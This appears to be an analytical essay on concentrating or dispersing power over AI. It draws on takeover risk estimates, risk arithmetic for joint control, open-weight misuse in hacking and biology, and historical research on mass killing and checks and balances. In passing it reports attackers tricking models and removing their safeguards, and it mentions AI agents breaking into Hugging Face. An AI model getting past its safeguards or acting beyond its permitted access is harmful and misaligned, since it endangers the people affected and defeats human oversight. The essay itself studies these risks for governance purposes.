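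Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training chatbots on human feedback, wants a pause for a more immediate reason. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. This is a judgement, and he expects sensible policies to lower the risk, though not to an acceptable level. He thinks developers should probably slow down now and use the time to prepare the security and governance they would need in order to stop later. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks only for himself.

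### Enforcing a ban

A ban on superintelligence needs someone to enforce it. If only a singleton could do that, those who want nobody to hold this power would first have to give someone a great deal of it. Limits on nuclear weapons are partial evidence that a ban could work without a singleton. As Bostrom observed in 2019, only nine states have these weapons, partly because of treaties, and the world has managed this without a world government. But the same treaties let the existing nuclear powers keep their arsenals, and decades of effort have produced only limited disarmament. A ban on superintelligence would have to bind the strongest states too, since they are the most likely to build it.

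Treaties have helped to limit nuclear weapons because bombs need rare materials. Guest and colleagues would restrict access to the AI equivalent, large computing clusters. As long as training a dangerous system takes huge numbers of specialised chips, inspectors can concentrate on chip factories and data centres and leave ordinary people alone.

Better algorithms would gradually weaken this kind of enforcement. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today and that the number needed halves every year. After ten years it would take about 100 chips, which could fit in an ordinary office. Enforcing the ban would then begin to resemble searching for glass and batteries in Bostrom's thought experiment, and governments might want his Panopticon to enforce it.

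Christiano would pause progress on the algorithms of the most advanced AI, which would keep this problem from growing. Algorithmic progress is harder to inspect than a data centre, because a researcher can have an idea without buying chips. Dangerous knowledge would also still exist during a pause. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Mowshowitz's summary of an interview, reports that Christiano worries that if a company built a very powerful system and delayed releasing it, someone would steal the system or the methods behind it. He therefore wants better security before anyone builds such a system.

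A ban could be worth having even if it only bought time. But its supporters need to get it in place while the chips are scarce and few organisations can use them, because enforcing the same ban later would require much more intrusive policing.

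## When dividing power lowers the risk and when it raises it

Naam wants almost everyone to have powerful AI, and he expects them to detect and resist one another's abuses. Bostrom fears technologies that almost everyone can use. In his example of nuclear weapons that are easy to make, nobody can stop a bomber in time. The two seem to disagree about whether spreading power is safe, but they also make different assumptions about whether people can stop one another. Madison's method differs from both because it makes officials depend on one another. A president, for example, cannot jail critics unless other officials cooperate.

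### The same people in different arrangements

Suppose each holder of a power has a 5% chance of wanting to use it for some terrible act, independently of the others. This figure and all the other inputs in these calculations are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance of the terrible act |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 0.05 | 5% |
| Joint control by three holders | 0.05³ | 0.0125% |
| Dispersal among ten holders | 1 − 0.95¹⁰ | 40% |
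| Ten holders who stop 90% of one another's attempts | 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.1)¹⁰ | 4.9% |

The people are equally bad in every row, but three who must all agree are 400 times safer than one, while ten who can each act alone are eight times as dangerous as one. If the ten police one another, they have to stop about nine attempts in ten to be as safe as a single holder of power. A hundred holders would have to stop about 99 in 100.

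Dispersal looks so dangerous here because each of the ten can do all the harm alone. Giving ten people copies of a power is different from splitting it into ten parts. If ten generals each command a tenth of an army and can do a tenth of the damage, the average damage is the same as with one general. But total ruin requires all ten to go bad, and the chance of that is about one in ten trillion.

Spreading a power can also make one terrible act less likely and another more likely. If ten companies have equally good AI, perhaps none could seize the country, because the other nine would resist, but each might be able to help someone make a biological weapon. Naam worries most about the seizure of power, and Bostrom's example is about destruction that is easy to cause, so each can be right about the act he has in mind.

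### Shared causes and wrongful refusals

The risk under joint control, where all three holders must agree, depends heavily on how independently they decide. Suppose each holder has a chance *p* of wanting the terrible act. In a fraction *c* of cases, a common cause, such as loyalty to the same party, makes all three decide alike, and in the rest they decide separately. The risk is then *cp* + (1 − *c*)*p*³. If *p* is 5% and *c* is 20%, the risk is about 1%, some 80 times what it would be if the holders always decided independently.

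Adding seven more signatories would barely reduce the risk, because the common cause alone contributes 1%. Halving *c* would halve the risk. Designers may therefore gain more by choosing holders with different training, owners or parties than by requiring more signatures. Common causes also weaken mutual policing, because a fault that affects every holder leaves nobody to respond.

Joint control also blocks useful acts. If each of three holders wrongly refuses a necessary act 10% of the time, the act fails 27% of the time. Requiring only two of the three to agree lowers that to 2.8%, but raises the chance of the terrible act from 0.0125% to about 0.7%.

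Many powerful organisations can each be put under joint control. If ten companies each need three independent consents before their AI can do something dangerous, the chance that any of them does it is about 0.12%. If the three people in each company share the 20% common cause, the chance rises to about 10%. Much of the risk therefore depends on how each company is controlled, not only on how many companies there are.

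### Harm from people who mean well

The unilateralist's curse makes dispersal dangerous even when every holder of a power means well. In the model that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg use to explain it, *N* people can each launch a project alone, and each wants to do so only if it would benefit the world. Each person relies on an estimate of the project's value that contains a random error. If the project is harmful and each person has a chance *p* of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that somebody goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is the earlier formula for dispersal with honest mistakes in place of bad intentions.

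For example, suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the project's true value is −1. One person would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with twenty it is 97%. In the paper's hypothetical example, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide it would be a mistake, and the twentieth does it anyway.

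In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released one or two dozen rabbits in Australia, expecting little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how to make a hydrogen bomb, and all kept it secret. Then staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

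Bostrom and colleagues propose that people share their evidence before anyone acts. People can also allow for the possibility that they are the most optimistic member of the group, by asking what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. In one version of the model, a person who alone could act would be justified in doing so at any estimated value above zero, but a member of a group of four should act only if the estimate is at least 1. Alternatively, the group can agree to follow a law or a majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar could agree on guidelines in February 1975.

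These remedies, such as holding a vote, work only if the people involved want to do good and will follow the rule, so they would not restrain a terrorist. People must also know that others face the same choice, which the staff of a secretive AI laboratory may not know.

The curse works in reverse when any member of a group can block a project, because the most pessimistic member then decides for everyone. The paper's examples include vetoes by the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, with the caveat that some of those reflect national interests rather than honest mistakes. A majority vote helps here as well, because one person's error no longer decides the outcome.

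Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought a leak would be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, builds on their concession.

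Ellsberg's case supports spreading the power to expose wrongdoing, which is itself a check on government, but gives little support to spreading the power to kill millions. A mistaken leak can do serious harm. A mistaken release of a pathogen could do far more, and no later vote could reverse it.

### How the advantage shifts

Mutual policing depends on how many attempts the other holders can stop, and that can change as everyone's technology improves. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and searches for software flaws. In both cases, when attackers and defenders all increase their efforts, the change helps attackers at first and defenders later.

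A zero-day is a software flaw that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender independently finds *D*. The attacker then has *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* zero-days on average. For a program with ten flaws, the results when both sides find the same number are as follows:

| Flaws each side finds | Average number of zero-days |
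|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders search only a little, they tend to find different flaws. Once defenders have found nearly all the flaws, attackers have almost nothing left to exploit. If both sides use similar AI tools and so find the same flaws, defenders benefit sooner.

Defenders gain the later advantage only if they can cover every point of attack and if full cover at a point is enough to defeat an attack there. Missile defence probably fails this test. If each of a warship's interceptors has a fixed chance of missing, then multiplying the missiles on both sides by ten also multiplies the average number that hit the ship by ten. The crew cannot surround the ship with a solid wall of interceptors, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

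The size of the advantage matters as well as which side has it. In the two-state model of *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do worst when attackers have a middling advantage, because they must spend heavily on deterrence and the wars that still happen are large. A strong advantage for attackers makes war more likely, but the wars tend to be shorter and cheaper. This result is about states deciding whether to go to war, so it gives little reassurance about terrorists.

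Garfinkel and Dafoe's model makes two simplifying assumptions that matter for AI: that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as a defender finds it. In practice, programmers keep writing new code, which can add new flaws, and a defender who finds a flaw still has to fix it and get the fix to every user.

### Open weights and hacking

Publishing a model's weights is almost pure dispersal. The developer cannot recall the model and, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, can no longer watch for misuse or ban users. The developer cannot impose joint control either, because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards and run the model in private.

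The security companies SentinelOne and Censys studied open models on publicly reachable computers for 293 days and found hundreds with the safeguards deliberately removed, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026). The researchers could read the operators' instructions to about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those instructions could enable harm.

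The harms ranged from hate speech and fraud to hacking, so the share of users who want a catastrophe must be far smaller. But even a tiny share matters if enough people hold the power. If ten million people had it and one in a million attempted a disaster, there would be about ten attempts. Others would need about a 99.5% chance of stopping each one to keep the chance that any succeeds down to 5%.

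Open models are also close behind the best closed ones at hacking. In mid-2026 AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, the best open model in its tests, and $85 with a comparable closed model. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-defended company.

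In August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported Z.ai's results for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Another open model, Kimi K3, did less well in independent tests. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers found it far behind the leading American models on offensive hacking, though ahead of GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

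Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* describes how researchers using AI found a way to attack PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites whose server language is known. Defenders found the flaw before attackers did and issued a fix on 21 October 2026. But details leaked more than 12 hours before the fix was due, according to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*, and Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, detected millions of attempted attacks. The initial fix did not cover older versions of PHP, and volunteers did much of the repair work, according to Sundararajan's *Black October*.

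AI is helping defenders find flaws faster than they can repair them. The Center for AI Safety reports that Google's researchers found the monthly number of publicly disclosed flaws had doubled during the year. The median wait between a fix and its release was 19 days for the Firefox fixes studied in Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. That is quick compared with the weeks or months companies often take to repair their own systems. Attackers can use that time to study a fix and learn how to exploit the flaw, as Epoch AI did with GLM-5.3.

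Evidence about the resulting harm is mixed. LB.ua's *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026) summarises a Reuters survey of 16 technology, insurance and security companies. Most saw 30–100% more attacks in October than a year earlier or in other months of 2026, and some security companies turned victims away. One American company tried to pay a ransom, but the hackers asked it to wait because they were too busy. But Rapid7 saw no rise in critical incidents despite 41% more attacks, and Sophos and Huntress had no more cases than a year earlier.

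Nathan Lambert, who defends open models, argued before most of these events that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Mythos had leaked as an open model. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by this but says he is nervous about it. He now thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software. He also notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox attack that Epoch AI built, for instance, a hacker would still have to get victims to visit a particular website.

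Open weights alone don't explain October's attacks. One of the teams that found the PHP flaws used OpenAI's closed models, and Naam says many attackers trick closed commercial models into helping them. Restricting open weights would have left those attacks possible and could also have weakened some defenders. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the work of Hugging Face's investigators, so they used open models.

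Naam expects defenders to gain the advantage eventually, but that depends on whether they can repair nearly everything. Sundararajan describes formal verification, a promising method that uses mathematical proof to check whether software meets its requirements. Anthropic applied it to more than 100 software libraries and found bugs that trillions of test runs had missed. But UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* reports that Sam Altman no longer believes people will be able to fix every bug. Defenders will probably gain the advantage sooner in browsers that update themselves than in old websites that nobody maintains.

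### Open weights and biological weapons

The case for restricting AI is stronger in biology, although there is less evidence of harm. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AI models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. The report puts open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with.

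In September 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. As CBS News explains, Anthropic could detect this partly because it runs the model itself, and it banned and reported the accounts. It could not have seen the same activity by someone running an open model at home.

None of this measures how much closer AI brings an amateur to a working weapon. Someone with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The developer of an open model loses the power to refuse requests, but suppliers can still refuse to sell, so screening orders for synthetic DNA becomes more important as open models improve.

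Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest why the advantage may never shift to defenders as it could in software. A browser's developer can send one fix to everyone overnight, while a vaccine takes far longer to develop, and health workers must then give it to people one at a time. Nobody can prepare a vaccine against every possible pathogen, though cleaner indoor air would protect people against many of them. A successful attack could also spread without further help from the attacker. Each holder of this power may be able to cause the full harm alone, as in Bostrom's vulnerable world, so others would have to stop almost every attempt.

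The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* offers nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. Such predictions are useful because they let both sides state in advance what they expect, instead of interpreting each incident afterwards.

### Choosing whether to spread a power

Anyone who wants to spread or restrict a power should first establish what one holder could do with it alone. If one holder could cause only a small part of a disaster, spreading the power may remove the worst outcome. If one holder could cause the whole disaster, the risk depends mainly on how many people hold the power, how likely each is to misuse it, and what share of attempts the others fail to stop.

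When the risk is small, it is roughly these three quantities multiplied together. If there are a hundred times as many holders, all equally dangerous, the risk stays the same only if each attempt is a hundredth as likely to succeed. Supporters of open weights need evidence that wide access improves defence that much, or that the new holders are much less dangerous than the old ones. Those who favour restriction need evidence that it would keep malicious people from using AI, even though they may steal a closed model or trick it into helping them, and that defenders would still have the tools they need.

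Anyone who proposes limiting a power to fewer people also needs to say what would restrain those who still have it. If only one company has AI, it can act alone unless it needs the consent of people who do not share its interests. If several people must consent, someone has to estimate how often they would all fail at once and how often they would block something necessary.

Delaying the release of a model's weights may sometimes be better than publishing them immediately or withholding them. AISI describes the months by which open models trail closed ones as time for defenders to prepare, and a developer could lengthen that time by giving defenders a model well before publishing its weights. This would help protect software that can be updated within weeks. It would help much less against a new pathogen, because even with a few months' warning that AI can help design one, defenders would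 not know which vaccine to make.

Uncertainty seems to favour keeping a model's weights closed for now, because publication is irreversible. But if a company or government used the delay to make itself impossible to remove, that would be irreversible too. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger when others can still force the model's holder to give up control.

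## What the record of governments shows

Some governments have killed their own people on an enormous scale, and researchers have compared them with governments that did not. These comparisons fall short of experiments because nobody assigns constitutions to countries at random. But they cover hundreds of governments, including many whose rulers were as bad as any that designers of a constitution must plan for in the worst case.

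### Concentrated power and mass killing

The political scientist R.J. Rummel coined the word "democide" for murder by governments. It covers genocide, massacres and executions without trial, as well as deaths from reckless cruelty, such as those in Soviet labour camps. He estimated that democide killed nearly 170 million people between 1900 and 1987.

Rummel, in *Democracy, Power, And Democide*, compared 214 governments from that period. He rated each on how far it controlled politics and the rest of society, including churches, businesses and the press. Liberal democracies were at one end of the scale and totalitarian states at the other. The correlation between this rating and killing by governments at home was 0.50, so the rating accounts for about a quarter of the variation in killing (measured on a logarithmic scale). Killing rose fastest near the totalitarian end. His highest estimate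 for the democracies was below his lowest for the authoritarian governments, and his highest for the authoritarian governments was below his lowest for the totalitarian ones.

Rummel counted 432 governments, 141 of which had committed democide. His sample included all 141, but only 73 of the other 291. He picked those 73 himself to get a wide variety, so the sample can't show how often a given type of government kills. He also added up deaths over a government's whole life, so the correlation doesn't show whether rulers killed after gaining total power or in order to gain it.

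He also had a narrower measure of how centralised political power was, which took account of constraints on the chief executive. It was less closely related to killing than the broad measure. This suggests that churches, companies and newspapers outside the government's control help restrain those in power, along with the branches of government.

Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, asked what makes mass murder more likely once a country is in a civil war or its regime has collapsed. She studied 126 such crises that began between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of them, a government or rival authority set out to destroy an ethnic, religious or political group. To find what distinguished these 35, she used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome.

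Her final model has six risk factors: autocracy, an ideology that justifies persecuting some group, rule by an ethnic minority, a previous genocide, much recent upheaval and little foreign trade. It classified 74% of the crises correctly.

| Country in crisis | Estimated chance of mass murder | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| No risk factors | 2.8% | – |
| Autocracy only | 9% | – |
| Much upheaval and little trade | 11% | 4–27% |
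| Much upheaval, little trade and autocracy | 30% | 16–50% |
| All six risk factors | 90% | 66–98% |

Autocracy multiplies the odds by about three and a half, so it adds the most danger where other factors have already raised the risk. The ranges are wide because there are only 35 cases.

These figures apply only to countries in crisis. According to Harff, full democracies rarely have crises, but partial democracies, especially poor ones, have them more often than autocracies. A partial democracy has a lower risk in each crisis (2.8% against 9% for an autocracy), but it would not be safer overall if it had crises more than about 3.2 times as often. Weak checks may therefore fail to make a country safer if they also make it unstable.

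Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, found a mistake in the timing of Harff's data. For crises that led to mass murder, she had measured conditions a year before the killing started, but for the others she had used a year close to the start of the crisis. Nobody could forecast with such a model without already knowing when the killing would begin.

Hazlett corrected Harff's analysis by measuring every country in the year before its crisis began. Two of Harff's predictors, a previous genocide and rule by an ethnic minority, then stopped being reliable, but autocracy became a stronger predictor. His coefficients imply that autocracy multiplies the odds by about 4.6, or by 5.8 once he drops the two unreliable predictors.

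### Which checks restrain killers

Autocracies usually lack fair elections, a free press, independent courts and limits on the executive all at once. Comparing them with democracies shows the combined effect of all four, but gives little evidence of which ones matter.

In *Rulers as Mass Murderers*, Aysegul Aydin and Scott Gates distinguish three features of a political system: how widely people take part in politics, how openly the country chooses its leaders, and how much others can constrain those leaders' decisions. They measured constraint using "veto players", whose agreement a ruler needs to change policy, and took their cases of mass killing from Harff and Rummel. Leaders under more constraint were less likely to target civilians, while participation and open recruitment made no detectable difference. In *From Repression to Genocide* (2008), they criticise most earlier work for assuming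 that broad participation is enough to make leaders benevolent.

This is the most direct statistical support for Madison's method, but elections may still matter. Legislators may be willing to use a veto only because voters, not the ruler, decide whether they keep their seats.

Constraints on the executive also seem to determine whether a strong army is dangerous. Earlier studies disagreed about whether military strength makes mass killing more likely. In *To Kill or to Protect*, Colaresi and Carey (2008) explain the disagreement by noting that a government can use the same forces to protect people or to kill them. In the state failures they studied, the effect of larger security forces on the risk of genocide depended on how constrained the executive was.

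Dividing the security forces may also help. In *The Differentiation of Security Forces and the Onset of Genocidal Violence*, Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago (2016) studied years of state failure between 1971 and 2003. They found that states with a larger number of independent military and paramilitary organisations were less likely to begin mass killings. However, rulers often divide their forces because they fear a coup, and these rulers may differ from others in ways that also affect the likelihood of mass killing.

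A free press could restrain rulers independently of any veto. Carey, González and Mitchell (2023) argue in *Media freedom and the escalation of state violence* that a threatened leader is more likely to escalate violence if he controls information, because he expects to face fewer consequences for it.

Some researchers doubt that concentrated power is the main problem. *State-Sponsored Mass Murder* (Krain, 1997) found that political openings, such as wars and sudden changes of regime, predicted genocide better than concentration of power did. Civil war was the most consistent predictor. *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities* (Hoeffler, 2016) reports that about 93% of mass atrocities between 1900 and 2013 took place during wars within states.

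Hoeffler reviewed nine large statistical studies and found mixed evidence on whether democracy reduces mass killing. One study, with data going back to 1820, found that high levels of democracy made mass killing rarer and smaller. Another compared 147 wars and found only a small effect. A third found no robust relationship. Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies treat war. If democracy saves lives mainly by preventing civil wars, a study that compares countries already at war will miss most of the benefit.

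### Do checks make countries peaceful, or the reverse?

Countries may adopt checks because they are already rich and peaceful. A government that faces no rebels gives up little by letting courts inspect its prisons. Peace would then explain both the checks and the lack of killing.

Harff partly avoids this problem by looking only at countries in crisis, so she does not compare Rwanda with Canada. She also tested infant mortality as a measure of poverty, but the results did not justify including it in her final model. Hazlett's correction helps further by recording the type of government before the crisis could have turned a democracy into an autocracy. But a long history of ethnic hatred, for example, could still cause both autocracy and genocide.

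Aydin and Gates used a random-effects model, which allows some countries to be persistently more violent than others for unmeasured reasons. But it assumes that those reasons are unrelated to the constraints on the ruler, which is the point in dispute.

Hoeffler notes that very few of the large studies address reverse causation, and that researchers have had more success within single countries. In Rwanda, for instance, heavy rain made some local roads impassable during the 1994 genocide, and fewer people died in villages that militias struggled to reach. Since the villages had no control over the rain, this is good evidence that outside militias caused much of the killing. Nobody has found a similar chance event that determines which countries have constitutions with strong vetoes.

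The statistics are therefore fairly good evidence that a crisis is more dangerous under an unconstrained ruler, but weaker evidence that giving an existing autocracy a new parliament or court would reduce the danger by the same amount.

### Famine and the press

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. A determined government can usually prevent a famine, because the people in danger are often a small part of the population, and it can give them food or paid work. Elections give it a reason to do so, and it can learn from newspapers where people are starving.

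Amartya Sen's best-known comparison is between China and India. Tens of millions of people starved in China between 1959 and 1961, while local officials reported harvests that did not exist. No newspaper could contradict them, and no opposition party could exploit the disaster. India was also very poor, but has had no famine close to that scale since independence in 1947.

This comparison can't show whether the press or the elections mattered more, and the two countries differed in many other ways. For example, India's government never tried to collectivise farming as fast as Mao did. The claim's wording also makes it harder to refute, since a defender can answer a counterexample by saying that the country was not really a democracy. Sen himself stressed that India's democracy had done much less about everyday undernourishment. Unlike a famine, undernourishment that slightly raises child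 deaths every year gives reporters no sudden crisis to cover and the opposition no one to blame.

### Victims without a share in the checks

Sen's claim applies only to independent countries, so it excludes the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed some two to three million people under British rule. Britain had an elected Parliament and independent courts, but Bengalis could not vote the British government out.

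Rummel's results in *Statistics of Democide* show a similar limit. The type of government was closely related to killing at home but largely unrelated to killing abroad. The book describes "islands of Power" that form inside democracies at war, where secrecy and official lies let some people act without accountability. One of his examples is Britain's bombing of German workers' homes in the Second World War, which Bomber Command publicly described as attacks on military targets.

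Democracies have also killed people within their own borders. Harff observes that democratic institutions for white majorities coexisted with ideologies that justified destroying indigenous peoples in nineteenth-century Australia and the United States. In such cases the checks may work well for those who have a say in them. A legislature that represents only settlers has little reason to stop a governor from taking land for them.

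The victims in Sri Lanka were not a minority in this sense. By mid-1989 the JVP, a Marxist movement drawn from the Sinhalese majority, was close to defeating the elected government and had refused to negotiate. In July the government let the army act as it chose. Death squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people, many of them young men from poor rural areas. A democracy that believed it was about to be overthrown had authorised mass murder, and the killing stopped the following January, well before an election could have changed the government's policy.

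The statistics may make states with strong internal checks look safer than they are. Harff's list leaves out killings in Angola in 1961–62 because Angola was then a Portuguese colony. Portugal was a dictatorship, but the same rule would leave out a massacre by a democracy in one of its colonies.

### How countries lose their checks

Even good checks protect people only while they last. Two economic models help explain when checks work and why people give them up.

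No constitution can specify what officials must do in every situation. Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) argue in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* that officials can abuse the discretion this leaves them, and that elections alone are not enough to stop them. Separating powers helps if the executive and the legislature have conflicting interests and neither can make policy without the other.

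Suppose a president decides how much tax to collect and a legislature decides how to spend it. Both would like to take some of the money for themselves. The president gains nothing from setting taxes too high, because the legislature would control the extra revenue. So he keeps taxes down, which leaves the legislature less to steal.

Separation can also make matters worse. *Separation of powers and accountability*, a working paper by the same economists, describes how a bad design creates a "common pool" problem. If each body can take money from the treasury without the other's consent, it enjoys everything it takes but bears only part of the blame. Two bodies with power dispersed in this way may steal more than a single ruler would, whereas joint control disciplines politicians.

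The model is about theft, in which the two bodies are rivals because neither can have money the other has taken. They may have no such conflict over persecuting a minority, and the same is true of Madison's ambitious officials.

Voters sometimes remove checks that are supposed to benefit them. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013), in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, suggest that they do this because a president who can't steal is cheaper to bribe. In their model, the poor majority elects a president who wants to redistribute income to them but also wants money for himself. Checks stop him from taking public money, so a rich elite can sometimes bribe him to abandon redistribution.

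The argument depends on extra money mattering less to people who already have a lot of it. Suppose a president's satisfaction is the square root of the money he has. If he has nothing, a bribe of 100 is worth 10 points to him. If he already has 900, the same bribe is worth only 1.6 points, and the elite would have to offer much more.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that redistribution would bring poor voters 100. Without checks, the president would keep 30 of it and voters would get 70. With checks, voters would get the full 100, or nothing if the elite bribed the president. On average, they do better with checks only if the chance of a bribe is below 30%. Voters are therefore more likely to abandon checks where the elite is well organised, inequality is high and the state could tax heavily.

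The model covers only one period. In it, an unchecked president takes some money but doesn't cancel the next election or jail the opposition. Voters who reasoned this way would compare average incomes and ignore the worst case.

Acemoglu and colleagues apply their model to Venezuela under Hugo Chávez. He was first elected president in 1998 and called an assembly to write a new constitution, which abolished one of the legislature's two chambers and gave the president more power, especially over the economy. In December 1999, 72% of those who voted approved it. Chávez gained the right to rule by decree for a year in 2000, for 18 months in 2007, and for another 18 months from December 2010. The opposition could still compete in elections, but it had little power to obstruct him between them. He remained president until he died in 2013.

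His supporters, like those of similar presidents in Ecuador and Bolivia, wanted to break the hold of an "oligarchy" over politics. That fits the model, although none of the three presidents publicly argued that checks make a president cheaper to bribe. The cases illustrate the theory but do not test it against other explanations, such as a popular leader's personal appeal.

In Bolivia, Evo Morales also wanted a single-chamber legislature and unlimited re-election. His party lacked the two-thirds majority it needed in the constitutional assembly, so he got neither, though the constitution that voters approved in January 2009 did increase his powers. The limit on presidential terms lasted only as long as judges were willing to uphold it. Voters refused to relax it in a 2016 referendum, but the constitutional court removed it the following year.

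Soldiers can remove checks much faster than voters or judges can. Chile was a democracy in 1972, which helps explain why Harff's model failed to predict the killings that followed the September 1973 coup.

Soldiers can also be the last check. Slobodan Milošević, the president of Yugoslavia, lost an election in September 2000 and refused to accept the result. On 5 October, huge crowds stormed the parliament in Belgrade. According to Kelley's study of these events, the military received an order to repress the protesters but shirked it. Milošević gave up the next day.

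Yet in 1998–99, by Harff's estimate, the Serbian authorities had killed about 10,000 people in a campaign against Kosovo's ethnic Albanians. Men who won't shoot at a crowd that might include their cousins may be much more willing to kill strangers of another nationality. The refusal to shoot at crowds stopped Milošević from keeping power, but only after the killings in Kosovo.

### Rulers who need nobody

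All the rulers in these studies needed other people, so the studies cannot directly show what would happen if AI ended that need. The best available substitute is to compare rulers and armed groups that depended on people to different degrees.

Hoeffler argues that armed groups are less likely to commit atrocities when they rely on local civilians for resources. Groups that live on foreign funding or the sale of natural resources can treat civilians worse without losing their income. The statistical evidence is mixed. One study she reviews links oil and diamonds to violence against civilians, while another finds no relationship between income from natural resources and genocide. Countries that traded more with others had a lower risk in Harff's model, which fits the same pattern, and this result held after Hazlett's correction. If dependence does restrain rulers, one who needed no workers,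 soldiers or trading partners could be more dangerous than any ruler in the data.

Mass killing has also required willing killers. Hoeffler cites research showing that leaders in Bosnia and Rwanda found it difficult to use regular soldiers against civilians, so they recruited thugs, some of them from prisons. In Rwanda, about 10% of the perpetrators caused 83% of the deaths. Most people's reluctance to kill was therefore not enough to prevent the 1994 genocide, and leaders with obedient machines would not need to find even a willing minority.

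The need for organisation has been another obstacle to mass killing. *State failure, genocide and politicide reconsidered* argues that a government whose institutions have collapsed lacks the means to plan and carry out systematic killing, even if its leaders have a stronger motive. A ruler with AI might keep those means even after his officials had fled or resigned.

The evidence on veto players applies better to AI where a refusal physically prevents an act, as it would if military AI could not operate without keys held by a legislature and a court. The evidence on divided security forces applies less well, because the forces that Pilster and colleagues studied had different people and commanders, whereas separate fleets of drones running copies of the same AI could all fail together.

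## Whether rivals restrain each other or race

When an American president and Congress fight over their powers, a court can settle the dispute under a constitution that binds both. States have no court above them that can make them obey. If one government breaks a promise to another, the injured government can retaliate or accept the loss. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning the lack of a common authority, not chaos. AI companies are partly in the same position. They are subject to national laws, but where no law limits how fast they develop AI, a company that slows down for safety has no assurance that its rivals will do the same.

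### The nuclear record

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought hostile states could restrain one another without a common authority if each could do the others unbearable harm. In a conventional war, an attacker may hope to win with tolerable losses. But a country with nuclear weapons can destroy the attacker's cities even while losing the war, so it can be safe without being as strong as its enemy. Waltz argued this in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). He called the weapons "a tremendous force for peace" in *Nuclear myths and political realities* (1990).

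Waltz expected nuclear weapons to spread slowly, and they have. He counted seven nuclear states in 1981, including India and Israel, and there are nine today. No two of them have fought an all-out war since both had the bomb. But India and Pakistan, which both held nuclear tests in 1998, fought in Kashmir the next year. Deterrence did not prevent that war, though it may have kept it small.

In a later book, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Scott Sagan argued against Waltz that more nuclear states would make the world less stable. His argument, outlined in Stanford FSI's *Arms Control*, begins with the armed forces and bureaucracies that handle the weapons. A government may have every reason to avoid a war and still start one because of a faulty alarm or an officer who exceeds his orders.

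During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a military base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off the sabotage alarm. Alarms rang at other bases too. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which was the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots thought war had begun, and a driver from the command post reached the runway just in time to stop them.

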